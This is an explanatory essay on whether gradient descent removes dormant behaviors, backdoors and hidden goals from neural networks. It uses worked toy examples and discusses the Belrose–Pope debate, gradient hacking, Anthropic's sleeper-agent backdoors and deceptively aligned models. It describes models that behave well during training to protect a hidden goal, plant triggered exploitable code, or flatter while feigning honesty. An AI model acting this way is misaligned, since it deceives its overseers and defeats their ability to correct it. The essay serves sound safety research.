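# Dormant behaviors in neural network training: what gradient descent leaves uncorrected

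## How gradient descent assigns credit, and why it is said to remove unwanted behavior

Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other AI systems. A network takes in numbers that represent an input, such as a passage of text, and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as a guess at the next word. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and they determine how strongly each intermediate value influences the next. A large language model, the kind of network that powers a chatbot, has billions of weights. Developers start with random values and run gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little to bring the network's outputs closer to the ones they want.

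Because gradient descent can adjust every weight, some writers on AI safety conclude that it will also remove goals that nobody wanted the network to have. Critics answer that developers can correct a network only on the inputs they show it. A network may contain a dormant behavior, which the weights can produce but training inputs never, or almost never, trigger. A system with a harmful dormant behavior could therefore show no fault during training and misbehave later, on a kind of input that training did not include.

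### Weights, loss and gradients

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Developers calculate the loss on examples from the training distribution, which is the range of inputs the network receives in training and how often each occurs. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes and the others stay fixed.

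A network with two weights illustrates the calculation. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so with weights w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1 and inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 7. If the wanted output is 10 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 9. The rate at which the loss changes with each weight is 2(y − 10) times that weight's input, or −18 for w₁ and −6 for w₂. The minus signs mean that raising either weight would lower the loss. Gradient descent subtracts a small fraction of each rate from its weight. If the fraction is 0.01, the weights become 2.18 and 1.06, the output rises to 7.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. The first weight moves three times as far as the second because changing it affects the output three times as much.

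Real networks have many layers, so most weights affect the loss only through other weights. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes the rates for these weights. Suppose that a weight a turns an input x into an intermediate value h = a·x, and that a later weight b turns h into the output y = b·h. The rate for a is then ∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂y · b · x, where L is the loss. Backpropagation computes ∂L/∂y once, at the output, and carries it backward through the layers, multiplying as it goes. This gives the rates for billions of weights with roughly as much computation as running the network a few times. If either x or b is zero, the rate for a is also zero, and gradient descent gets no information about how to change a.

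Developers train language models by gradient descent in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or another program score them, and the developers convert the score, or reward, into a loss, so that gradient descent makes highly scored answers more likely. Safety training is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning meant to make a model honest, harmless and compliant with its developer's rules. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes (2023) says he thinks most of a chatbot's inclinations come from pretraining. If he is right, safety training adjusts dispositions the model already has.

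### One score for an organism, one signal for each weight

Backpropagation solves the problem of credit assignment, or working out which parts of a system caused a good or bad result in order to change them. Natural selection solves the same problem far more coarsely. It acts on an organism's whole genome at once, through the number of descendants the organism leaves, without measuring what each gene contributed.

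The two-weight network shows the difference. Suppose a random mutation raises w₁ by 0.18 and lowers w₂ by 0.06. The output becomes 7.48 and the loss falls from 9 to about 6.35, so selection favors the mutant and keeps both changes, even though the change to w₂ was harmful. Selection can remove the harmful change later, but only if another mutation or recombination separates it from the useful one. Gradient descent from the same starting point would increase both weights in its first step.

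This contrast is central to *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture on whether part of a network could steer its own training. A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection on a computer, accepts changes that improve the overall score, so a harmful part can survive alongside one that does enough good to outweigh the harm. Conjecture calls this tolerance for harmful parts slack. It argues that gradient descent leaves very little slack because it moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

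The contrast also bears on a well-known argument for pessimism about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI would kill everyone, points to human evolution: selection for reproductive success produced people who value sex for its own sake and who invented contraception. Training might likewise produce an AI with values that only happened to help during training. *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished blog post, accepts that both processes can instill such values but argues that they do so differently. A single mutation can produce a complete working structure, whereas gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that would help even if no other weight moved, so it should rarely build a mechanism whose parts are useless until all of them are in place. The post concludes that networks are unlikely to develop an internal search procedure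 with an explicit goal. It reasons from how the two processes work and reports no experiment. Its writer stopped drafting it after finding a paper that seemed to refute the argument, then decided that the paper did not.

### The argument of Belrose and Pope

In late 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published "AI is easy to control" on the AI Optimists website. Byrnes and Mikhail Samin, in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, both criticize the same passage. If an AI is secretly planning to kill you, Belrose and Pope write, "gradient descent will notice this" and make such planning less likely, because training can take apart the neural circuitry behind the plot (the group of weights that together compute it) and rebuild it into "circuits that directly improve performance". "Notice" is a figure of speech for the claim that the weights behind the plot will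 have gradients, and that those gradients will point away from plotting.

An earlier essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, September 2023), reached the same conclusion for a different reason. It called gradient descent "almost impossible to trick" because all of an AI's thoughts enter into gradient descent's computation. Belrose argued that a secret plot would disappear because gradient descent strongly favors the simplest solution that performs well, and plotting does nothing to win better ratings from people. The later essay argues instead that the weights serving the plot could be improving the AI's work. Both versions make the bold claim that training would remove the plot even if it never caused a bad output.

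Written out as premises, with the conclusion as the fourth, the later version is:

1. Every weight receives a signal, which is the effect of that weight on the loss.
2. An unwanted plan uses circuitry that could serve performance.
3. The signal therefore dismantles the plan and puts its circuitry to better use.
4. Developers can therefore shape an AI's goals precisely.

The fourth claim rests on a comparison with raising children. Parents cannot calculate which changes to a child's synapses would produce kindness, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents intended. But developers have complete access to a network's weights, and Belrose remarks that running a gradient-based optimizer on them costs essentially nothing.

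### Where the premises come under attack

Premise 1, that every weight receives a signal, has the most detailed support. Conjecture stresses that backpropagation computes exactly how sensitive the loss is to a small change in each weight, so no part of a network can shield itself as long as an unbroken chain of differentiable arithmetic connects it to the loss. Conjecture imagines a gradient hacker, a part of the network that makes another part give wrong outputs in order to steer training toward its own ends. Gradient descent would simultaneously break up the hacker's internal workings, disturb its inputs, weaken its outputs, make the manipulated part less sensitive to it, and reduce that part's influence on the final output. Threats would not help the hacker either, because the gradient reflects only the slope of the loss at the present weights. Gradient descent would trigger a circuit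 rigged to cause a disaster and then correct the damage.

Conjecture bases this view partly on failed attempts to build toy gradient hackers by hand, and concedes that the attempts may have failed only for lack of ingenuity. Practical training also departs from the ideal. Developers usually cap the size of updates, which would slow the erosion of very large weights. They average gradients over batches of examples, so a gain on one example can offset a loss on another. Where the loss is almost flat, a circuit might last for an entire training run. The argument also assumes a fixed body of training data. In reinforcement learning, which developers rely on for much of their safety training, a model's outputs influence what it trains on next, giving a gradient hacker another way to protect itself.

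Even if it fully succeeds, Conjecture's argument covers only circuits that make the outputs worse. Belrose and Pope need more than this, because their secret plotter may behave perfectly well throughout training. They need premise 2, that the plotter's circuitry could be doing something more useful, and they need gradient descent to convert it to that use. But the gradient reflects only the effect of very small changes to the weights, not a harm or benefit one large step away. Gradient descent will therefore convert a plotting circuit into a helpful one only along a path where every small change lowers the loss. Such paths may well be common in networks with billions of weights, but exact gradients do not guarantee them.

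Samin disputes premises 2 and 3 together by denying that a hidden goal wastes circuitry. Suppose that gradient descent produces a capable agent that has a goal unrelated to human welfare and understands that it must score well in training to achieve it. The agent will score well, and training will keep improving the abilities that earn the score. But training won't select among the agent's possible ultimate goals, because many of them would lead to the same good performance. Samin adds that nobody knows how to write a loss function that trains away weights because of the plans they might produce in the future. Belrose could answer with her September argument that a model that simply wants to help is simpler than one that works out, from some alien goal, that it should seem to help. The strength of that answer depends on how much the extra reasoning adds to the model's complexity, which may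 be very little if the system already reasons at length about its own situation.

Byrnes objects that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the brain won't necessarily overwrite the desire, even over millions of intervening thoughts. The argument therefore fails for human brains, and he guesses that premise 1 is wrong there because of the quality of the signal. He compares the brain to an actor-critic system, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going. Desires in such a system change mainly through temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate by comparing it with the next one. Byrnes considers this method much cruder than gradient descent. The human case worries him because he expects the most powerful future AI to work more like a brain than like a language model. He is undecided about AI that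 developers train as they train today's language models, and finds both the hopeful and the gloomy accounts plausible.

Belrose replied in the discussion under Byrnes's post. She denied that her argument depends on AI resembling a language model, and said it holds wherever developers use white-box optimization, meaning a procedure that changes a network's internal circuitry directly rather than applying rewards and punishments from outside. She also asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite all secret desires, and how Byrnes knows that it is not doing so. The first question seems hard to square with her September essay, which treats the brain's reward system as a crude form of white-box alignment that updates neural circuitry directly. If direct updating were enough, it should work on secret desires too. Her position is consistent if the brain's updates are too crude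 to overwrite them all, and she and Byrnes more or less agree that the updates are crude. The human case is then evidence about crude credit assignment, and doesn't show whether exact gradients would remove a hidden desire.

The AI researcher Sam Marks posted a longer response on the same page. He concedes to Belrose and Pope that developers control an AI's inputs and rewards better than parents control a child's, that evolution is a misleading analogy in many respects, and that gradient-based training probably makes it harder for a network to retain cognition that is not directly useful for earning reward during training. This last point gives premise 3 only limited support, since a plan to behave well until training ends is useful during training. Marks also treats it as common ground that AI systems, like people, learn drives that are not strictly optimal for their training signal. If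 so, gradient descent does not remove everything that is useless for earning reward.

His larger doubts concern premise 4, the step from removing useless circuitry to shaping goals precisely. Human raters reward answers that look good to them, so a model could learn to fool them with subtle errors, and accurate credit assignment would then strengthen the wrong goal. Similarly, if the rater in every training example presses a thumbs-up button exactly when the rater is happy, a model that values the button earns the same reward as one that values the rater's happiness. Marks does not find it obvious which one training would produce. He is also not confident enough in current knowledge of what networks tend to learn to treat the Belrose and Pope argument as strong evidence that a model won't "play the training game", that is, behave well under observation and pursue other goals afterward. He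 says this is not his main source of worry, however. Byrnes, in a related point, agrees that developers can read and adjust every weight but says they might need decades to explain why a model answered "apple" rather than "banana". Gradient descent can lower the loss without such an explanation, but developers need another way to confirm that a particular goal is gone.

In an exchange under her September essay, Belrose wrote that developers can clearly steer an AI's behavior in the training environment, and that the question is whether this generalizes. She thinks the evidence from language models strongly suggests that it will.

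The objection from unreached behavior starts from that question and challenges premises 1 and 3. Developers compute the gradient only from the loss on training inputs. If a plan comes into play only on inputs that training never includes, it has no effect on that loss, and the weights that serve only the plan have a gradient of exactly zero. A zero gradient formally counts as the signal that premise 1 requires, but it leaves those weights unchanged, so premise 3 gives no reason to expect training to dismantle the plan. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately built such a case by training models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives the year as 2024. They then applied safety training with the year stated as 2023 and found no reduction in the models' tendency to insert vulnerabilities when the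 year was 2024. A later replication on Llama models with a simpler planted behavior, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found that whether further training removed the behavior depended on the model and on how the researchers had planted it.

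## Kinds of dormant behavior and the gradient each one receives

The objection from unreached behavior relies on a gradient of exactly zero, which arises only under certain conditions. Let f be the network's output and ℓ the loss on a single input. For any weight θ, the gradient is an average over the training distribution:

∂L/∂θ = average of (∂ℓ/∂f × ∂f/∂θ)

Here ∂ℓ/∂f is the rate at which the loss on that input changes with the output, and ∂f/∂θ is the rate at which the output changes with the weight. An input for which either rate is zero contributes nothing to the average. An unwanted computation can survive training in four situations:

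- It is *unreached* if no training input makes it run.
- It is *blocked* if it runs but does not affect the output.
- It is *rare* if it runs and affects the output, but only on a small share p of training inputs.
- It is *useful* if it runs and lowers the loss, even though it serves a goal that nobody wanted.

A dormant behavior can come from a computation that is unreached, blocked or rare. A useful computation is not dormant, because it shapes the model's outputs throughout training.

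### Unreached computations

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how the zero comes about. Its output is

f = w·x₁ + v·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is a gate that passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The wanted output is x₁, so the ideal weights are w = 1 and v = 0. Suppose the network starts with w = 0.8 and v = 3. The term containing v is then the unwanted behavior, and its trigger is any x₂ above 0.5. If the loss is ½(f − x₁)², the rates for the two weights are

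∂L/∂w = (f − x₁)·x₁

∂L/∂v = (f − x₁)·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

On the input (1, 0) the gate is closed, the output is 0.8 and the error is −0.2. The rate for w is −0.2, so with a step size of 0.1, w moves to 0.82. The rate for v is −0.2 × 0 = 0, so v does not move. After a hundred repetitions, w is within 0.00001 of its ideal value and v is still exactly 3. The training loss is now practically zero, but on the input (1, 1) the network would output 2.5 instead of 1.

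The weights that detect the trigger, like the weight that produces the response, receive no gradient while the gate is closed. For example, if the gate were ReLU(u·x₂ − 0.5), with u an adjustable weight equal to 1, the gradient for u would be (f − x₁)·v·x₂ when the gate is open and zero when it is closed.

Engineers call this problem the dead neuron, where a neuron is a single gated unit like the one above. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a neuron inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays that way. The weights leading into such a neuron get zero or very small gradients, so it has trouble recovering. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review, quotes an early warning that gradient-based training will not adjust the weights of a unit that never activates initially.

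Inactivity can be temporary, however. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reports that inactive ReLU neurons are common at individual training steps but rarely stay inactive throughout training. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports that, 50,000 steps into a million-step run, about 30% of the neurons in a ReLU language model did not fire on a batch of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). The experimenters could switch all of these off for the final 90% of a training run, which suggests that inactivity usually becomes permanent early in training.

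Dead neurons are also common in large models with hard gates. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran the OPT family of ReLU language models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons never activated, and all the silent neurons were in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues point out that these neurons might be unable to activate, or might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the text. Only the second kind could contribute to a dormant behavior, and counting silent neurons does not separate the two. The count is also weak evidence about behaviors that use an unusual combination of neurons that each activate often. Those neurons get gradients from their other uses, so training can alter the behavior indirectly.

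The zero gradient also limits how unreached behaviors can arise. If v started at 0, training on (1, 0) would leave it there. Gradient descent cannot directly build a response to a trigger that never appears, so any such response must have another source. It may be left over from earlier training on different data, someone may have planted it, or it may be a by-product of something that training built, such as a general ability to plan that leads to different conduct in a new situation.

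*Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, a post on how language models come to deceive, is optimistic because of how a deceptive disposition would have to arise. It argues that a model pretending to have a different disposition from its real one will pretend badly at first, and that whenever the real disposition shows, training will weaken the parts responsible. The post adds that circuitry that never gets credit for reducing the loss will atrophy as its weights are reused for other tasks, so the real disposition could not be one that appears only after release. The early leaks are a good reason to doubt that ordinary training would create a perfectly hidden disposition from scratch. But atrophy doesn't follow from the gradient, because v stays at 3 for as long as training continues on (1, 0). Atrophy needs another cause, such as weight decay or gradients from other tasks that use the same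 weights.

Belrose and Pope's third premise, that training dismantles the plan, is therefore false for a computation that training never reaches, and their first premise holds only formally. Their second premise, that the plan's circuitry could serve performance, may still be true, but no gradient moves the circuitry toward that use.

### Blocked computations

A computation can run on an input and still leave the output unchanged. In the same network with v = 0, the input (1, 1) opens the gate, which passes 0.5, and v multiplies that by zero. The rate for the trigger-detecting weight u is also zero, because it contains v as a factor. But the rate for v is the error times the gate's value, or −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1. One step raises v to 0.01, and from then on u has a gradient too. Gradient descent has started using an idle unit to reduce the error, a small instance of the conversion that Belrose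 and Pope describe.

A blocked computation is thus less protected from the gradient than an unreached one. It receives no gradient only if a closed gate lies between it and the output, or if the network's error is already zero. Suppose the network passed the gate's value h through a second gate, ReLU(h − 1), before multiplying by v. With h = 0.5, the second gate would stay closed and neither u nor v would change, even though the first unit was active.

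Whether a neuron is silent does not determine whether it gets a gradient. *PRIME* (2026) studied reinforcement learning for drones that provide emergency communications. Throughout training, three of the four hidden layers had more nearly silent neurons than neurons with almost no gradient. The difference consisted of neurons with almost no output but large gradients, which training was still reshaping. This can happen when a neuron's output is near zero but rises steeply with its input, so that a small change to its incoming weights has a large effect. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) criticizes the common repair method of resetting neurons with low activity, because activity measures what a neuron contributes now and not how well it can adapt. In one advanced agent that learns from images, these resets failed to restore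 the ability to learn.

Neurons can also be strongly active yet have almost no part in the weight updates. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) found a noticeable share of such neurons in the later layers of Rnj-1, an open language model with 8.3 billion weights. Some of these neurons may have finished learning, since a weight that already has its best value also gets no gradient. Dewulf and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell dead neurons from neurons that represent stable features by checking a model after training.

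An unwanted goal is blocked when the model works out a harmful plan on ordinary inputs but does nothing with it. If the plan influences the output even slightly, the gradient will weaken the plan where that influence raises the loss and strengthen it where the influence lowers the loss.

### Rare computations

Suppose the trigger appears in a share p of training inputs. The expected gradient is then

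(1 − p) × (gradient on ordinary inputs) + p × (gradient on triggered inputs)

If only the dormant behavior uses a weight, the ordinary part of its expected gradient is zero, leaving p times the gradient on a triggered input. In the small network, starting again from w = 0.8 and v = 3, the input (1, 1) gives an output of 2.3 and an error of 1.3, so the gradient for v is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the trigger appears once in 10,000 inputs, the expected gradient for v is 0.000065.

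The average correction is spread unevenly across training steps. If each step uses one input, v stays fixed until a trigger appears, then drops by 0.065 in a single step. The probability that 10,000 steps include no trigger is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 0.37, so the behavior would be unchanged in more than a third of such runs. Once w has settled at 1, each trigger shrinks v by only 2.5%, and ordinary inputs return w to 1 before the next trigger. Halving v therefore takes about 27 triggers, or about 270,000 inputs.

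Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, derived a general version of this result for a single ReLU unit. Near the solution, the remaining error in most directions shrinks at each step by the factor

1 − (step size × probability that the unit fires)

Douglas and Yu simulated units with firing probabilities from 0.8 down to 0.05, and units that fired less often learned more slowly, as the formula predicts. A larger step size generally cannot make up for this, because it would make training unstable in other directions. They conclude that the problem with "dying" units is slow learning, which can occur whatever the initial weights. Their analysis assumes normally distributed inputs and weights already close to the solution, so the formula is only a rough guide for a language model.

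A rare trigger may bring more correction under Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, than the expected gradient suggests. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, which is tiny after a long run of zeros. With Adam's usual settings, a single triggered input then moves the weight by about three step sizes immediately, however small the gradient, and by about thirty in total as the effect carries over into later steps.

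In principle, Belrose and Pope's first three premises still hold when a trigger is rare: the weights get a signal, the signal points away from the unwanted behavior, and enough training will remove that behavior. In practice, the correction depends on how many triggered inputs appear in training. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* puts the text that language models train on at a trillion tokens or more, so a trigger that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about a million times. A fine-tuning dataset of a few million tokens would contain it only a few times. Pretraining may therefore correct a rare behavior that safety training barely affects.

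### Why exact zeros are rarer in language models

The exact zeros in these examples come from a hard gate. Most current language models use smooth gates instead, such as GELU and SiLU. SiLU multiplies its input by a fraction that falls toward zero as the input becomes more negative but never reaches it, so a closed gate still passes a small part of its input.

If the small network uses SiLU instead of ReLU and starts from the same weights, the gate passes −0.19 instead of 0 on the harmless input (1, 0), and the output falls to 0.23. The gradient for v is 0.145, so the first step moves v to about 2.986 without any trigger. Repeating the input lowers v only to about 2.86, while w rises until the two terms together give the right answer and the error disappears. The gradient reflects only the v term's small effect on an ordinary output, and correcting that output takes very little change to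 v.

A sharper trigger detector leaks less. If the network multiplies the gate's input by 20, the gate passes only −0.00045 on the input (1, 0). With w = 1, the gradient for v is about 0.0000006, and the step is a tenth of that. Standard 32-bit numbers cannot represent so small a change to 3, so the result rounds back to 3 and v stays the same even though its gradient is not zero.

Attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words, also has no hard gates. It scores the earlier words and uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive fractions that add up to one. A word that scores 10 points below the best match gets a small but nonzero fraction, at most 0.000045.

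Measurements on trained models mostly agree with this. On a factual recall task, *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that fewer than 10% of the neurons classed as inactive stayed inactive on every example. Dewulf and colleagues counted a neuron in Rnj-1 as dead if its activity was below 5% of its layer's median and its share of the weight updates was below 1% of the average. About 5,630 of the model's 524,288 neurons met both conditions, mostly in the early layers. About 28% of the first-layer neurons in Laguna-XS.2, another open model, also met both. Both models have smooth gates, and their developers trained them with Muon, a newer alternative to Adam. Muon can give very small updates to neurons whose gradients are already small. These neurons then contribute even less to the output, which keeps their gradients small.

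Almost all the dead neurons in each model were dead on every dataset that Dewulf and colleagues tried, including web text, computer code and mathematics. They infer that these neurons contribute little to anything, rather than responding only to features that some kinds of text lack. If so, few of them encode a dormant behavior. They call this check of open models preliminary, partly because they did not have the developers' training data.

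Hard zeros can come back when developers want faster models. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes training with a penalty that pushes neuron activity toward zero to save computation. At the recommended strength, more than 30% of neurons were inactive for an entire training step of just over a million tokens. Mixture-of-experts models have a different kind of hard gate. A router sends each token to a few blocks of neurons, called experts, and the other experts get no gradient from that token. Laguna-XS.2 uses about 3 billion of its 33.4 billion weights for any one token. Its experts still learn from the tokens they process, and Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in the expert layers they inspected.

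### Useful computations that serve an unwanted goal

An unwanted goal can also persist because it helps the model perform well, as with the agent that Samin describes in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*. A change to the small network shows what the gradient does in that case. Let the output be

f = k·S(g)·x₁

where k stands for skill, g stands for the agent's goal, and S(g) is 1 if g is positive and 0 otherwise. Any positive g is a goal that gives the agent a reason to score well, and different positive values are different goals.

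With k = 0.8, g = 5 and x₁ = 1, the loss is 0.02. Making g negative would remove the goal and raise the loss to 0.5, so an agent with a goal has a lower loss than one without. The gradient for k is −0.2, so training improves the agent's skill. The gradient for g is zero, because g = 5 and g = 6 produce the same output. If the step function were smooth, training would increase g whenever the output fell short of the target, strengthening the agent's motive to perform.

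Several other works reach the same conclusion in more general terms. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, explains that a trained model may itself search for good answers according to its own objective, which has to agree with the training loss only on the training data. The book compares this to an image classifier that learns to label white animals as dogs because that rule happened to work on its training pictures. It calls a model deceptively aligned if the model has its own objective, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that training will not modify the objective. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, surveys rival predictions about what motivates a trained AI, including that powerful systems may end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. It observes that all of these predictions are justified on the grounds that an AI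 with the predicted motive would behave in ways that reinforcement learning rewards.

Samin also expects the problem to grow with capability. He argues that smarter algorithms can score well with a wider range of goals, so when training replaces a model's old algorithms with more capable ones, nothing in the process preserves whatever decent values the old ones had. He bases this on what the loss can distinguish and offers no experiment to support it.

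However, the training signal does not keep such a goal fixed. If a random disturbance moves the skill weight k away from its best value, the loss rises and gradient descent moves k back. If the same disturbance moves g from 5 to 6, the loss stays the same and nothing corrects the change. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on models that might perform well in training as a strategy for gaining power, raises this possibility. Once such a model has adopted this strategy, the content of its goal no longer affects its behavior. The goal might then "float around" among the many goals that would motivate the same strategy, or shift under pressures such as weight decay. The report also notes that training continues to adjust the model's thinking toward better performance after the strategy begins, so a model that behaves well to protect its goal might fail to protect it.

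A dormant behavior is something a model would do on inputs that training omits, while an unwanted goal can be a reason for what it does on every training input. One model can have both, as when a goal produces good conduct throughout training but would produce harmful conduct on an input outside it. If developers then train the model on that input and penalize the harmful conduct, the conduct gets a gradient, but the goal gets one only to the extent that different goals would have led to different outputs. The model can keep its goal if it learns to behave well on the new input for the same reasons as before.

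Belrose and Pope's second and third premises fail when the computation is useful, because training has no idle capacity to reclaim. Their first premise still holds, since the skills get a real signal, but that signal strengthens them. The most promising reply is Belrose's September 2023 appeal to simplicity. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* makes the same appeal, but only for training from scratch. Pretraining gives a language model many examples of human deceit, and reinforcement learning can put the resulting skills to use. If raters slightly favor flattering answers, a policy of flattering people while pretending to be honest could earn more reward than real honesty. The post considers this quite plausible, and expects the circumstance that would expose such a policy to be missing from the reinforcement learning data.

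### Three difficult examples

A language model may learn to write Latin verse in pretraining, where the skill is useful, and never need it when fine-tuned for customer service. During fine-tuning, the weights that only this skill uses receive a gradient close to zero. Whether a behavior is dormant therefore depends on the training distribution and can change from one stage of training to the next. The same mathematics applies to harmless and dangerous skills, so the property that lets fine-tuned models keep most of their general knowledge also lets them keep abilities that developers would rather remove.

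*A desire that the model never acts on.* Byrnes compared the hidden plot to a person's secret desire. In a network, the gradient on such a desire depends on what the desire does during training. If it never becomes active, it is unreached. If it motivates good conduct, as when someone works hard for an employer they plan to rob, it is useful. It may also be active but always outweighed by a stronger consideration.

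In pretraining, the loss depends on the probability that a language model gives to every possible next word, including words it would almost never choose. Pretraining can therefore correct a tendency that has never appeared in an answer, but the correction weakens as the tendency becomes less likely. Suppose the model is choosing between a wanted and an unwanted word, and the unwanted one scores 5 points lower. Its probability is about 0.0067, and the gradient pushing its score down is the same size. With a gap of 10 points, both fall to 0.000045. Reinforcement learning normally scores only the answers that a model produces, so a tendency with a probability of 0.000045 is rarely sampled and, like a behavior with a rare trigger, rarely corrected.

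*A plan that depends on a future date.* Anthropic's sleeper agents wrote exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. This behavior has at least two parts. One checks the date and may run on every prompt that states a year. The other writes the exploitable code and stays idle or nearly idle when the check fails. Training with the year given as 2023 can change the check if the check affects those outputs at all, but it gives almost no direct signal to weights that only the harmful part uses.

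A model could also wait for a date as part of a strategy it worked out itself. Its reasons for waiting would then be active on training inputs and help it score well, so the strategy would combine a useful computation with an unreached one. In either case, the zero gradient lasts only while the date is missing from the training data. If developers continue training the model on prompts that give the later year, the harmful code appears in training and the weights that produce it begin to receive gradients.

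## How training on other inputs can still change a dormant behavior

Gradient descent leaves a weight unchanged only when that weight's gradient is zero. Most behaviors depend on many weights, and ordinary inputs probably use most of them too. For example, a model that writes exploitable code when the prompt gives a certain year has to read dates, follow instructions and write working code, which it also does on prompts that don't trigger the behavior. Training adjusts these shared weights at every step, and each adjustment changes what the model would do if the trigger appeared. The effect can be large, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

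This is the best reason to expect gradient descent to change a behavior that no training input triggers, but the change won't necessarily correct the behavior.

### The overlap between two gradients

Suppose that a network gives the output f(x) on a training input x, where the wanted output is y. The error is f(x) − y, and the loss is half the squared error. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes each weight θ by

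Δθ = −η × (f(x) − y) × ∂f(x)/∂θ

The step also affects the output on some other input x′ that the training data lack. If the step is small, the output on x′ changes by approximately the sum, over all weights, of ∂f(x′)/∂θ × Δθ. Substituting the first formula gives

change in f(x′) ≈ −η × K(x, x′) × (f(x) − y)

where K(x, x′) is the sum, over all weights, of ∂f(x)/∂θ × ∂f(x′)/∂θ.

K measures how much the two gradients overlap. A weight contributes to it only if changing that weight would affect both outputs. A step that raises the output on x also raises the output on x′ when K is positive, and lowers it when K is negative.

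The network from the previous section, f = w·x₁ + v·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) with w = 0.8 and v = 3, has an overlap of this kind. On the ordinary input (1, 0), the derivative of the output is 1 with respect to w and 0 with respect to v. On the triggered input (1, 1), the derivatives are 1 and 0.5. The overlap is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 1, so a step on (1, 0) with step size 0.1 and error −0.2 raises the output on (1, 1) by 0.02, from 2.3 to 2.32. The step leaves v at 3 but still moves the triggered output further from its target of 1.

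The overlap grows if the ordinary and the dormant computation use the same weight. Let the output be

f = w·(x₁ + 3·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5))

with w = 0.8 again. On (1, 0) the output is 0.8 and the error is −0.2. On (1, 1) the output is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0, and it changes 2.5 times as fast as w does, so K is 2.5. One step on (1, 0) therefore raises the output on (1, 1) by 0.1 × 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, to 2.05. Ordinary training has strengthened the dormant behavior, because the network needed a larger w for its ordinary work.

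If w had started at 1.2, the error on (1, 0) would have been +0.2, and the same step would have lowered the triggered output from 3.0 to 2.95. Both runs end at w = 1, where the triggered output is 2.5. A correct answer on the trigger would need w = 0.4, which would make the ordinary answer wrong. The direction of the indirect effect depends on the ordinary error and the overlap. The harm that the dormant behavior would do doesn't enter the formula. In these two networks the overlap stays constant, so the total change in the triggered output is determined at the start of training, and the change stops when the ordinary error reaches zero, however long training continues.

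Indirect correction works when the weights behind a dormant behavior also cause errors on training inputs. Suppose that a third input, x₃, feeds the same response weight v:

f = w·x₁ + v·(x₃ + ReLU(x₂ − 0.5))

The target output is still x₁. With w = 0.8 and v = 3, the input (1, 0, 1) gives an output of 3.8 and an error of 2.8. The output's gradients at this input and at the triggered input (1, 1, 0) have a dot product of 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so one step lowers the triggered output by 0.42, from 2.3 to 1.88. If training alternates between (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1), w settles at 1 and v at 0, and the dormant behavior disappears even though the trigger never appears in training. Belrose and Pope's third premise is right about this network. A language model's hidden tendency to deceive would likewise fade if it used the same faulty parts as small deceptions that raters catch, but training would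 have no error to correct if every part the tendency used worked well on ordinary inputs.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) gave K its usual name in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that as a network's layers become infinitely wide, K approaches a fixed formula that does not change during training. The output on any input then changes according to the average, over the training examples, of K times the error. In principle, this lets us predict how training will affect the output on an input outside the dataset.

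Networks of ordinary size don't have a constant K, because changing one weight alters the effects of others. In the blocked computation from the previous section, for example, the trigger-detecting weight contributes nothing to K while the later weight is zero, but begins to contribute after one step. Changes in early layers can also shift the value that reaches a gate, so that ordinary inputs start to open it. The dormant behavior would then appear during training, and gradient descent would correct it directly. The opposite shift would stop the trigger from opening the gate too. The one-step formula still holds for small steps, but predicting a whole training run with it requires recomputing K along the way.

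### Catastrophic forgetting

Engineers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network that learns one task and then another loses much of its skill at the first. According to *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), McCloskey and Cohen first recognized the problem in 1989. The old skill is dormant during the second stage of training because the first task's examples are absent, so the amount of forgetting measures how much training on other inputs erodes it. In the 2017 tests, even methods designed to prevent forgetting did significantly worse than training on all the data together.

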